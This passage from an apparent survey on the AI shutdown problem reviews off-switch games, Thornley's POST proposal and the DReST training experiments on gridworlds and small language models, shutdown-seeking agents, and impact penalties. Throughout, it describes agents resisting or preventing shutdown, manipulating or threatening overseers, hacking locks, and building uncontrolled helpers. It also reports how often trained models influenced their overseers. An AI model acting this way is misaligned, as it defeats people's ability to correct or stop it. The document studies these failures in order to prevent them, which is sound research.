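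The fix is to have the robot treat the person's moves as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted the L would put the block on top, because that rules out the other shape, so the robot now takes a block at the side as evidence for the other shape. Critics had worried that such a robot depends more on assumptions about human behaviour. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, even if those assumptions are wrong, the robot responds more to what the person does and so leaves her with more control. This doesn't answer Carey's objection, because the person still can't ask for a third shape that isn't on the robot's list.

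Another worry was that assistance games are too hard to solve at a useful size. *AssistanceZero* (2025) made progress on this with an assistant that helps people build in the video game Minecraft. *The Oversight Game* (2025) puts the number of possible goals in that setting at more than 10⁴⁰⁰. *AssistanceZero* also argues that assistance games could remove an incentive to deceive that arises when developers train a model to produce answers people rate highly. Success at building houses is evidence that the method can scale, but we can learn little from it about whether a capable assistant would accept shutdown.

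Freedman and Gleave suggest a lower target, since a robot that defers in most cases, especially when the possible harm is great, might still prevent the worst outcomes. The arithmetic partly supports this. If the office robot thinks its plan has a 1 percent chance of being worth −10,000 instead of −10, deferring to a person who errs 5 percent of the time is clearly better than acting. But the robot has to recognise that the catastrophe is possible, and Carey's faulty robot didn't.

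### Accepting shutdown as evidence or as an order

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes the general objection that a robot of this kind can do even better than deferring if it learns what people want by observing them and then stops deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had similarly acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information may disable its switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. In the plant example, if the robot could learn the colleague's wishes for certain just by watching her, acting on them would be worth 6. Deferring to her would be worth 5 if she errs 10 percent of the time.

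Defenders can reply that this is harmless. A robot that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting, and stopping it would only make things worse by people's own standards. This defense depends on the robot learning correctly. If its list of possible preferences is wrong, more evidence can make it confident of a wrong answer, and it will stop listening to the people who could have corrected it.

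This obedience differs from the kind that Soares and colleagues asked for. Their first requirement is that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, even if the agent considers the press a mistake. The robot in the off-switch game ignores presses it considers mistaken. Carey's hard-coded shutdown makes no such exception, as long as the robot can't get around it. Neither does the ranked objective that Nayebi proposed in 2025, which puts deference above the task and, as *The Oversight Game* notes, doesn't need the agent to be uncertain about preferences. A car built to either design would also obey the toddler's order to stop, unless its designers had specified whose orders count.

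## Removing preferences over how long the agent runs

A robot that defers because it is unsure what people want can stop deferring once it is sure. An agent that had no preference about when it shuts down would have no reason to interfere with its off switch, whatever it believed. Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about why a useful agent of this kind is hard to build. He then looked for an assumption in the theorems that a designer could drop, and proposed an agent that never ranks a longer run against a shorter one.

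### Three theorems about the button

In the first theorem, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and these actions affect only the chance of a press. If the agent prefers the outcome it expects without a press to the one it expects after a press, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause one. It is sure to leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

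The second theorem implies that a useful agent will rarely be in that position. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts, and can find between zero and five of them in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. Suppose it values a short run with three facts exactly as much as a long run with two. It must then prefer a short run with four facts to the long run with two, and a long run with three facts to the short run with three. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs are ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30.

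The third theorem is about how much the agent will give up to keep running. Any reasonably patient agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. Suppose it also doesn't care whether it shuts down right after finding the 50 facts or runs another day and finds none. Then it would give up today's 50 facts to be running tomorrow. The more patient it is, the more it will give up. As with the coffee robot, the loss from a delay gives less protection the more patient the agent is, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

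Between them, the theorems assume that:

- the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available;
- it looks at least one step ahead;
- it does not mind tampering with the button as such;
- its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C;
- it likes a better chance of a preferred outcome, and does not care how probability is divided between outcomes it values equally;
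- its preferences are complete, meaning that it either ranks two options or values them exactly equally;
- it is patient enough to accept some losses now for larger gains later.

An agent that is certain to leave the button alone must violate at least one of these assumptions. Dropping some of them would make the agent useless, since an agent that can't look one step ahead can do very little. According to Thornley, utility indifference drops the first assumption. Training an agent to dislike tampering would drop the third, but he doubts that anyone could tell whether the dislike covered every method, including decoy buttons and misleading arguments, or was strong enough to outweigh an unusually large gain. His own proposal drops completeness.

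### Ties that no improvement breaks

People often have incomplete preferences. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No set of scores can describe these choices, because pistachio would have to score the same as both kinds of mint, which must themselves have different scores. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random.

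His condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end in shutdown after the same number of steps, but none between trajectories of different lengths. The ice cream customer would choose pistachio if the mint were bad enough, but a POST-agent would not prefer a long run to a short one however much the long run improved.

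Benavoli and colleagues also argue for incomplete preferences and separate shutdown from the task. In their version of the problem, each option pairs a shutdown instruction with a task outcome, and the ranking of the outcomes must not depend on the ranking of the instructions. But their robot still aims to satisfy the person's preferences, whereas Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if the agent's goals are bad.

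Choosing at random would be alarming if the agent resisted shutdown half the time, and the coffee robot could do that. Jamming its switch rules out an early stop and driving straight doesn't, so the two options have different possible run lengths and the robot would have no preference between them. Thornley replies that a competent agent never treats a length as impossible. If it did, no evidence could change its mind, and it would accept a bet against that length on any terms. So in the real world, resisting and allowing shutdown both leave some chance of every length, and the agent can compare them one length at a time.

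If an ice cream shop spun a wheel to pick your flavour and offered to bias the wheel for a dollar, you would keep the dollar unless you preferred some flavours to others. Thornley expects competent agents to reason in the same way. He proves that if a POST-agent, which has preferences only between runs of the same length, reasons like this, it will never give anything up to shift probability from one length to another. He calls this property Neutrality. When two options cover the same lengths, and one is at least as good at every length and better at one or more, a neutral agent picks that one.

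His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips, which people want to shut down early. The last row is an addition, to show how the same rule makes an agent efficient:

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes late | Chance that it comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
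| Allow shutdown but work carelessly | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An ordinary planner resists shutdown because resisting has the highest expected total, 1.8 paperclips. A neutral agent ignores the last two columns. It allows shutdown because that yields more paperclips than resisting, whether shutdown comes early (1 to 0) or late (3 to 2). Careful work likewise yields more than careless work in both cases. The agent makes as many paperclips as it can for each length of run and gives up none to change the length.

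Neutrality does not settle the choice when one option is better if shutdown comes early and another is better if it comes late. Suppose an agent earning money for its user can make $1 now and nothing later, or invest and make nothing now and $3 later. Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up an option's utility across the possible run lengths and ignores how its actions change the probability of each length. Taking the dollar scores 1 if shutdown comes early and 1 if it comes late, for a sum of 2. Investing scores 0 and 3, for a sum of 3, so the agent invests. Designers can give some lengths more weight than others, such as when they expect most runs to be short.

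An agent that follows this rule acts like a person who is certain that nothing they do affects when they will die. Such a person would still save for next year but would spend nothing on living longer. The agent can still look both ways before crossing a road, because Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, and a car accident doesn't send that signal.

### Cases in which a neutral agent may still resist

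The proof that a neutral agent allows shutdown assumes that resisting always makes the agent less able to achieve its goal. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, because time and energy used to resist can't also go into making paperclips. One exception is an agent that blocks the shutdown button by building its paperclip factory on top of it, only because that is the best site. He suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

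Another exception arises when the agent would learn something useful from surviving after it tries to resist shutdown. Suppose it would take survival as a sign that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips before a late shutdown, instead of the 2 in the table. Resisting is then worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late, so Neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley replies that surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would hardly change its chance of survival. He also expects the agent to be less sure of what people will do than of its own power, in which case surviving without resisting would be better news.

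The agent also has a version of the fault that led the indifferent agent to build a mechanical arm. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the agent's later work will be profitable. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that resists shutdown only if the work will be profitable. Late shutdowns would then coincide more often with profitable work, and in Thornley's example the expected payoff given a late shutdown rises from 2.5 to 3.33. The agent builds the robot if doing so takes few enough resources. But once the coin has landed, the agent has no reason to spend resources on resisting shutdown, so the problem arises only if it can commit itself in advance. As with Holtman's car factory, the designers have to make sure that such arrangements require a lot of resources.

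A neutral agent might also build agents that are not neutral. Copies of it would be neutral, and Thornley argues that making a capable non-neutral helper would probably take a separate training process, which people could watch for. But POST does not itself rule out such a helper if building one is worthwhile however long the agent runs.

### A reward that shrinks with repetition

Indifference and the off-switch game mostly specify what an agent should maximise. Thornley's proposal also includes a way to train it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, have an agent play a series of short runs in the same small grid, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. Their reward is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). In the i-th run of the series, a coin of value c earns

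λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series of the same length as this one, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m gives a perfect short run and a perfect long run equal rewards at the start. The factor in front then shrinks each time the agent repeats a length.

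Suppose λ is 0.8, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the short run twice. On its third run, N is 2 for the short length and 0 for the long one. A perfect short run now earns 0.8¹ = 0.8, and a perfect long run earns 0.8⁻¹ = 1.25. The agent would do best by alternating, but it can't observe or remember what it did in earlier runs, so it can only choose at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward chooses every length equally often and collects as much as possible within each.

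They measure the two parts separately. Neutrality, as a score, is the entropy of the lengths chosen:

Neutrality = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

where p(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90 percent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen:

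Usefulness = Σ p(l) × (expected coins at length l) / (most possible coins at length l)

In the main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best short run collects a coin worth 2, and the best long run collects a coin worth 3. An agent that always chooses the best long run collects 3 and has a Neutrality of 0. An agent that splits its runs evenly between the two collects 2.5 on average and has a Neutrality of 1. Both have a Usefulness of 1, so Usefulness does not reflect the 0.5 that the neutral agent gives up on average.

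Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in nine such grids, and the agents learned to be useful and neutral. They did not need many more runs to learn to collect coins well than agents with an ordinary reward did. Because the agents learned each situation separately, the experiment could not show whether their behaviour would carry over to new situations.

### Tests on new grids and language models

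Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on others, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. In DeepMind's off-switch gridworld, the A2C agent had learned to disable the interruption. On the new grids, the DReST agents had Neutrality scores of about 0.75 and 0.77, while agents trained with the ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents were also more useful, by 11 percent with PPO and 18 percent with A2C.

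That gain surprised the researchers. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from relying too much on the details of those grids. The percentages refer to Usefulness as defined above, so they don't mean that the DReST agents collected more coins in total.

The team also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and gave it 100 scenarios in which influencing a human overseer would raise its expected reward but lower its reward at each run length. Models with ordinary training influenced the overseer 91 percent of the time, and DReST models did so 47 percent of the time.

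Later tests used two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each training prompt offered a good and a bad short run, and a good and a bad long run. The test had 500 prompts of a different kind, in which the model could make a trade that lowered its score at each run length but made a longer run more likely. As with resisting in the paperclip table, the trade raised the expected score. After training, Qwen's mean probability of making the trade fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, the trade was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models. Afterwards, it was the most likely choice on under 1 percent of prompts for Qwen and on none for Llama.

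The models had trained only on runs of known length, so this is some evidence for the step in the theory from POST to Neutrality. But a neutral agent would never accept a lower score to influence shutdown, and a probability of 0.30 is far above zero. In control tests, Llama also tended not to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. It seems to have learned partly to leave shutdown alone, regardless of the effect on its score. That mistake is safe in these tests, but Thornley worked out the consequences of a different rule.

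The prompts also spelled out the options, scores and probabilities, whereas an agent on a long task would have to work out for itself that calling a colleague away to a meeting makes its run longer. Nobody knows whether the training would hold in a far more capable agent with a bad goal, the case the proposal is meant for. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil than good goals, because it is simple and trainers can easily observe how long a run lasts. Cullen and colleagues have not yet compared the two.

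### Does a request to stop change the problem?

Thorstad doubts that the theorems establish much of a problem. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk than drop it, but drops it when told to. The first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, and a request to stop can change those preferences in two ways.

A request to stop can influence an agent through its beliefs. People who urgently ask an agent to stop have probably seen a danger, so the agent should raise its estimate of how badly things could go if it continues. It may then prefer to shut down, as the robot in the off-switch game does. A request can also influence an agent through what it cares about. An agent that values people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, so it violates the assumption that tampering doesn't matter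 in itself.

The theorem still holds after the change in beliefs. If a request makes the agent prefer shutdown, the agent will try to bring shutdown about, as the theorem predicts. Thorstad shows that the theorem doesn't determine which preference an agent will have after a request. To predict resistance, we must also assume that the agent badly misunderstands what people want or hardly cares. He accepts that agents will not always do what we want, but thinks it is a much stronger claim that an agent would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

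Thornley does not need every agent to be like that. He calls POST a "third line of defence", after training agents to do what people want and training them not to resist shutdown. Its value depends on its drawbacks and on how likely the first two are to fail. Neither philosopher estimates that likelihood.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that the safety tax, or loss of performance, is high. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which extends it to five. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in two steps and two coins in five. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 2, while an agent that is as neutral as possible presses it half the time and averages 1.5. Both get the maximum Usefulness score. If the longer run instead offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral one would average 50.5.

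As Thorstad says, the number of coins lost can grow without limit. With two equally likely lengths, the loss is never more than half of the total. With ten, if only the longest yields any coins, the loss is 90 percent.

He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they should not pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather have kept the money. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a driver refuses to pay for protection for a car, and replies that the POST-agent does not make this mistake. The driver prefers an intact windscreen to a smashed one, whereas the agent has no preference between a long run and a short one. This reply defends the agent's consistency, but its users may still want the extra coins.

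Another possible reply is that the random choice belongs to training, where the agent knows how long each run will be. In the real world, where every length is possible, a neutral agent does not toss a coin. But it still gives no weight to the benefits of running longer, and Thornley's own example shows how expensive that can be. An agent can earn $1 for its user by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100. Working leaves a 99 percent chance of that and stealing leaves 1 percent:

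| Action | Total if shutdown comes early | Total if it comes late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | $3 |

The neutral agent steals, because stealing pays a dollar more at either length. Thornley accepts this drawback but points out that the agent then lets people shut it down. They can retrain it to count stealing as a loss, after which it works instead of stealing. In his view, only POST has to be right the first time, and people can correct the agent's other preferences by trial and error.

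This reply works well for mistakes that people can notice and undo, but less well for an action that does irreversible harm before anyone can press the button. The agent also has no general reason to avoid actions that would make people want to stop it, so its designers have to teach it about each kind of bad behaviour. In Thorstad's example, though, people who want the longer run can extend it themselves. The tax is highest where the agent would have to secure the extra time on its own, which is also where an agent that valued extra time would be most dangerous.

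### Can others exploit the agent?

A standard objection to incomplete preferences is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes this as a case where an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. Suppose a POST-agent has a plan for a long run that collects two coins. Someone offers to exchange it for a short run with one coin. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. It is then offered a long run with one coin, and it may accept again. It now has a worse version of its original plan.

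*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them by committing themselves in advance or modifying themselves, which would bring back the preference about when to shut down. In a comment on the paper, Thornley agreed that the rule it considers, in which the agent judges each trade without looking ahead, leads to such losses, but objected that other rules do not. An agent can decide at the outset which outcomes it will accept and keep to that plan, so it would refuse the second exchange. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves theorems supporting the claim that incomplete preferences need not lead an agent to choose a strategy worse than another available to it.

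Gustafsson considers it irrational to let a preference depend on past choices in this way. Thornley thinks the important question is whether designers can train an agent to keep to its plans, since such an agent has no need to complete its preferences. The designers then have to train the agent to make decisions this way as well as to satisfy POST.

Neutral agents are also open to a different money pump, because they can prefer X to Y but reverse that preference when each is mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. Keeping to a plan made in advance helps less here, since an agent that plans ahead may commit to resisting shutdown after good news, as in the coin example. Thornley replies that changing its own preferences would be difficult for an agent and would use up resources. If it did so anyway, it would choose the method that used the fewest resources, which he expects people to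 notice in time to shut it down.

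## Making shutdown the agent's own goal

Thornley's agent gives up nothing to delay or hasten its shutdown. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. People keep the off switch out of its reach and grant it access in return for useful work. Soares and colleagues had dismissed such agents because too large a reward for shutdown gives an agent a reason to provoke people into pressing the switch. Goldstein and Robinson think that designers can manage this problem, and that the goal has an unusual advantage because an agent strong enough to escape people's control would use that strength to shut itself down.

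This proposal breaks Thornley's rule that an agent should neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. Thorstad keeps only the ban on preventing it, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

### Working for the off switch

In one of Goldstein and Robinson's examples, people worry that an agent will learn to hack, so they put its shutdown button in a safe with cryptographic locks and offer to open the safe once the agent has completed its tasks. The agent's best way to reach the button is to do the work, unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and shuts itself down.

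Some numbers show how the agent's ability determines what it does. Suppose that shutdown is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and people open the safe after ten steps of work. Working is then worth 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. The agent could instead spend two steps trying to crack the locks and, if that fails, do the ten steps of work afterwards. If its chance of success is p, trying is worth

0.81p + 0.282(1 − p)

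This is more than 0.349 only if p is above about 13 percent. An agent that is bad at hacking therefore does the work, while an expert hacker shuts down after two steps without having done anything useful.

People can put different barriers between the agent and shutdown to guard against different dangers. If they don't want the agent to get online, they can store the shutdown procedure on a website, so that getting online lets it shut itself down. If they worry that it will learn to disobey, they can order it not to shut down, so that it can reach its goal only by disobeying. Goldstein and Robinson call this strategy "beneficial goal misalignment", because people don't share the agent's goal but set things up so that pursuing it helps them.

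### Is shutdown easy to specify?

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. A designer could define it as computing activity falling below a threshold, and could train for it by giving the agent a large reward whenever it presses a shutdown button. The same goal would work for an agent doing any job, from managing a business to writing code.

They acknowledge that an agent rewarded for the press may come to value the press itself, disconnect the button and press it repeatedly. They suggest building the goal of shutdown into the reward scale instead, an idea from Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016). *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* studies idealised agents that receive no observations or rewards after they die, which makes death worth exactly zero. Such an agent avoids certain death if every reward is positive, and takes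 the first fatal action available if every reward is negative. For example, an agent that earns 0.7 per step with a discount factor of 0.9 expects a total of 7 and stays alive. Subtracting 1 from every reward turns the total into −3, so the agent does better by dying. In most models of an endless run, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change what the agent does, but here it can, because the value of death stays at zero while the value of staying alive falls.

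Martin and colleagues suggested that a shutdown goal could work as a tripwire, with the agent destroying itself once it was competent enough instead of improving itself further. They conceded that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that it would be hard to design a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself.

Training could also go wrong if people reward steps towards shutdown to speed up learning. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that, in a simple three-state world, even a slight tendency to reward the means as well as the end can produce the worst possible behaviour. The agent stays at the halfway point instead of going on to the goal, because it can collect the small reward at every step but reach the large one only rarely. Shutdown fits this pattern, since an agent can collect the reward for it only once. If standing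 next to the button earns 0.2 per step and pressing it earns 1, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can get a discounted total of 2 by standing there forever.

Another problem is defining what has to stop. In a comment on Goldstein and Robinson's 2023 draft, Gwern Branwen asked what shutdown would mean for a swarm of language-model processes that can copy, retrain and modify the model they run on. If a modified copy doesn't count as the same agent, the original can leave it running and still achieve its goal. Goldstein replied that an agent with human-level general intelligence would have some concept of itself, and that for an agent built around a stored memory, shutdown could mean adding nothing more to that memory. Branwen objected that such an agent could still keep its notes elsewhere or install itself on other machines. Shutdown is easy to define for the coffee robot because it is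 a single machine, and much of the goal's claimed simplicity depends on this.

### Conitzer's safety valve

Conitzer gives the agent a primary goal of being shut down and a secondary goal of doing the useful task, which it pursues if it fails at the first. People don't have to promise it anything, because an agent that can't reach its switch still has the task as a goal in itself. Conitzer compares the arrangement to a safety valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high.

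He imagines the agent inside two nested enclosures, with the off switch between them. The outer enclosure should be as hard to escape as possible. The inner one should be deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability also gives the agent a quick way to reach the switch. If people worry about unrestricted web access, a single visit to a particular public website could shut the agent down. If they worry about manipulation, solving puzzles about what other people are thinking could open the inner enclosure, provided that the puzzles are easier than manipulating someone. Ordinary tripwires depend on monitoring an agent that may be trying to avoid detection. Here, people don't have to detect the dangerous ability themselves, because the agent knows about these exits and its goal is to be shut down.

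Eric Zhang had posted a similar ranking of goals online in *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* (2023). His exits, the ways an agent could shut itself down, were also puzzles, and he worried that they could encourage the abilities they were meant to detect. To detect an agent's awareness of its own situation without encouraging it, he suggested a puzzle that an unaware agent would not notice. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that a shutdown goal gives an agent much more incentive to develop dangerous abilities, because abilities such as hacking help with most goals.

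If shutdown takes absolute priority, any chance of reaching the switch, however small, outweighs all the useful work, and the agent may never start on its task. Conitzer expects that designers can make giving up on the switch after a short while clearly the best choice. One way would be to make shutdown worth 1,000 hours of work. The agent would then stop trying once an hour's effort had less than a 0.1 percent chance of success. But an agent that had become able to do work worth a million hours would gain more from doing it than from shutting down, so designers would have to cap the value of the task below that of shutdown.

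### Doing harm to get switched off

An agent that can't reach the switch may still be able to make people press it. Several readers of the draft pointed out that the quickest way might be to do something terrible. If the agent in the earlier example can get itself switched off in three steps by threatening people, doing so is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, more than twice the value of working.

The draft's reply was that manipulation would do no significant harm, since it would only lead to a shutdown, after which people could start again with another system. This overlooks whatever the agent does before people press the button. One reader suggested that people commit to giving in at once, so the agent would not need to carry out its threats. Another answered that this removes the usual deterrent. An agent that threatens to blow up a building unless it gets money for a staple factory risks being shut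 down, which would end its chance of making staples. If the agent's goal is shutdown, people who shut it down to defend themselves give it what it demanded.

In the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson treat such behaviour as a sign that people have designed the agent's surroundings badly. They propose a "slow shutdown" for agents that misbehave, in which people reduce the agent's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone, but stop just short of switching it off. In the example, a delay of eight steps or more makes threats worth less to the agent than work. But the agent now has a reason to prevent a slow shutdown, or to hide whatever would lead to one, so part of the original shutdown problem returns. The draft instead proposes separate buttons for a "happy" shutdown that the agent seeks and a "sad" one that it avoids, but this has the same weakness.

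Conitzer answers that if an agent can manipulate people but can't reach the switch, its inner enclosure is too strong. If it could manipulate someone into doing serious harm, it could presumably also persuade them to visit a website, which would be quicker. He admits that designers may get some of these judgments wrong. His answer is weakest for harm that takes little skill, because an agent may be able to delete a customer's files long before it can persuade anyone to do anything.

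Goldstein and Robinson also consider using shutdown-seeking agents only to test whether the development process is safe, and then deploying agents with other goals. This would spare users the manipulation and the loss of useful work, but they acknowledge that the deployed agents would not have the tripwire.

### Making certain of staying off

The agent may also do too much to make sure it stays off. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* describes an extreme case in which an agent builds a helper to take over all the matter in the universe, so that no accident can ever switch the agent back on. Rating all outcomes equally would not solve this, because the objective would then give the agent no reason to choose harmless behaviour over anything else. Arbital's standard is that the agent should simply switch itself off, even if it could bring about any other outcome directly.

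Goldstein and Robinson call such excess "entrenchment" and argue that shutdown is less prone to it than other goals. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, so it always has a reason to count again or make more. An agent that has shut down can't do anything further. It also can't mistakenly believe that it has succeeded, since anything with beliefs is still running. Any excess would therefore have to come before the agent shuts down. They think an agent would usually do better to press the button straight away, because people might stop it if it tried to overpower them first.

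That reply works for an agent that only needs to switch off once. If the goal is to stay off, the agent also has to consider what people will do afterwards. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that somebody will restart it. Pressing the button at once then succeeds with a probability of 0.99. If an attempt to disable everyone who could restart it would fail 5 percent of the time and leave it running, pressing at once is still better. But if the attempt would fail only one time in a thousand, disabling people is better, because it succeeds with a probability of 0.999. The protection therefore disappears in the highly capable agents that the tripwire is meant for. Goldstein and Robinson add that people who notice such an attempt can let the agent shut down, but this makes the attempt less risky for the agent.

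A strong preference for early shutdown would help keep the agent from delaying shutdown to prevent a restart. With a discount factor of 0.9, delaying shutdown by one step reduces its value by about 10 percent, far more than the agent could gain by preventing a restart. But the same discount factor made threats more attractive than ten steps of work. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the agent would gain less than a tenth of a percent by making threats instead of working, but it could take dozens of steps to disable people and still benefit.

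Conitzer shares the concern that an agent might blow up the world to shut down, or first create other powerful systems to check that it had succeeded. He would make the switch simple, fast and reliable, and define the goal as shutting down by pressing the button. He would also ask for a graceful and quick shutdown, which designers might specify with the impact penalties described in the next section.

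The agent might also build a dangerous helper to earn its shutdown sooner. Goldstein and Robinson expect the agent to worry about losing control of the helper, as people worry about losing control of an AI, and so to give the helper a shutdown goal too. A reader of the draft objected that the agent needs the helper to behave only until people approve the work. The agent could keep a dangerous helper under control until then and shut down, leaving people to deal with it.

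### Restarts and dependence

An agent that shuts itself down before doing its job is a failed product, and its owners will want to fix it. Goldstein and Robinson count this as an advantage, because each failure is safe and teaches people how to design better barriers. Conitzer worries that if people restart the agent each time it stops, with the switch a little harder to reach, they will gradually remove the safeguard until the agent can do something dangerous before it can reach the switch. He would want them to study each shutdown and learn something reassuring before continuing, but doubts that competing developers would be so careful. Even if they were, a dangerous ability that nobody had anticipated could eventually appear. He says any scheme that relies on shutting down worrying systems has this problem.

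The opposite failure is an agent that stays on for too long. Society could come to depend on a powerful system that works for years and then shuts itself down. Conitzer recommends ways to shut down that an agent finds either immediately or never, so that any shutdown happens before people rely on the system. People could also go back to an earlier, less capable version, if the shutdown did not cause damage too quickly. That might fail if a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, had enabled the agent to shut itself down, because earlier versions could then use the discovery to do the same.

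### What a proof would have to assume

Conitzer sketches a proof that people using his scheme would never create a dangerous AI. He describes each system by a list of scores, one for each capability, and makes four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous list of scores, there is a list that is lower on every score and still sufficient to get out of the inner enclosure. Every list above that lower one is sufficient too.
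2. Developers will at some point try a system whose scores lie between the two lists, and will finish evaluating it before they try a stronger one.
3. That system will immediately get out and press the button.
4. The developers will then immediately stop creating stronger systems.

Suppose a system scoring 8 for hacking and 6 for persuasion would be dangerous, and scores of 5 and 4 are enough to reach the switch. Developers who first build a system scoring 6 and 5 will see it shut itself down, and will stop before they get to 8 and 6. If they jump from 4 and 3 straight to 8 and 6, they get no warning. The first assumption also rules out relying on a single route to the switch, because a system scoring 9 for hacking and 1 for persuasion needs a route that takes almost no persuasion.

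Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and offers the proof mainly to show how much could go wrong. The first assumption requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability. The third is that training has given the agent the intended goal. The last requires people to stop when they may have the most to gain by continuing.

He also considers the weaker claim that adding a shutdown goal to other safety measures can only help. It could help even if designers overlooked some dangers, because an ability they did anticipate might appear first and lead the agent to shut down. But he sees no general proof that the goal does no harm, since it might shut down an AI that would have escaped control and, by luck, benefited people. To rule this out, he would have to assume that people want every AI whose abilities make them uncomfortable to be shut down. The blackmail objection suggests that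 even this assumption is not enough, because making shutdown the primary goal could give an agent that would otherwise have done its task safely a reason to threaten people.

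## Penalising lost options: relative reachability

An agent that accepts shutdown, or even seeks it, can still flatten the plant on its way to the coffee. Its designers could penalise it for flattening plants, but it would be just as careless with anything else they forgot to penalise. Leike and colleagues, whose gridworlds test for side effects as well as off-switch behaviour, call listing such constraints labour-intensive and brittle. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that the list also has to grow with the agent's abilities, since a very powerful agent with the goal of filtering spam could shut down the internet, while a weak one would just sort messages.

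AI researchers met a similar difficulty decades earlier in the frame problem, which is how to describe what an action changes without listing everything it doesn't change. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that could infer in a formal language which strategy would achieve its goal. Such a program has to represent that moving a block changes its position but not its colour, the other blocks, the table or the weather, and nobody could write a rule for each thing that stays the same.

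The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical version of the problem as "more-or-less solved". Many planning programs assume that an action changes only what its description lists. A designer worried about side effects would like a similar default for objectives, under which everything outside the task description *should* stay the same. That default is harder to get right, because tasks require some changes that nobody lists and the world also changes by itself.

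### A general penalty on impact

Armstrong and Levinstein give the agent the objective

U = u − μR

Here u is the task objective, capped so that the agent can't justify an enormous impact by an enormous success. R measures the agent's impact, and μ is the weight given to that impact.

They measure impact against a world in which the agent never ran. Physically, the two worlds always differ, since one displaced atom displaces others. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching on the agent makes to the probability of any combination of their values:

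R = max |P(values | agent on) − P(values | agent off)|

The agent may alter the weather by moving a few air molecules, but if it can't predict the result, its estimates of these probabilities hardly change. Taking over the world would change them a lot. The hope is that with enough variables, every route to power will disturb at least one of them.

The variables still have to reflect what people care about. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of such proposals, describes an agent whose work slightly unbalances the Earth and so shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If R counts displaced mass, killing everyone changes it very little compared with shifting the orbits.

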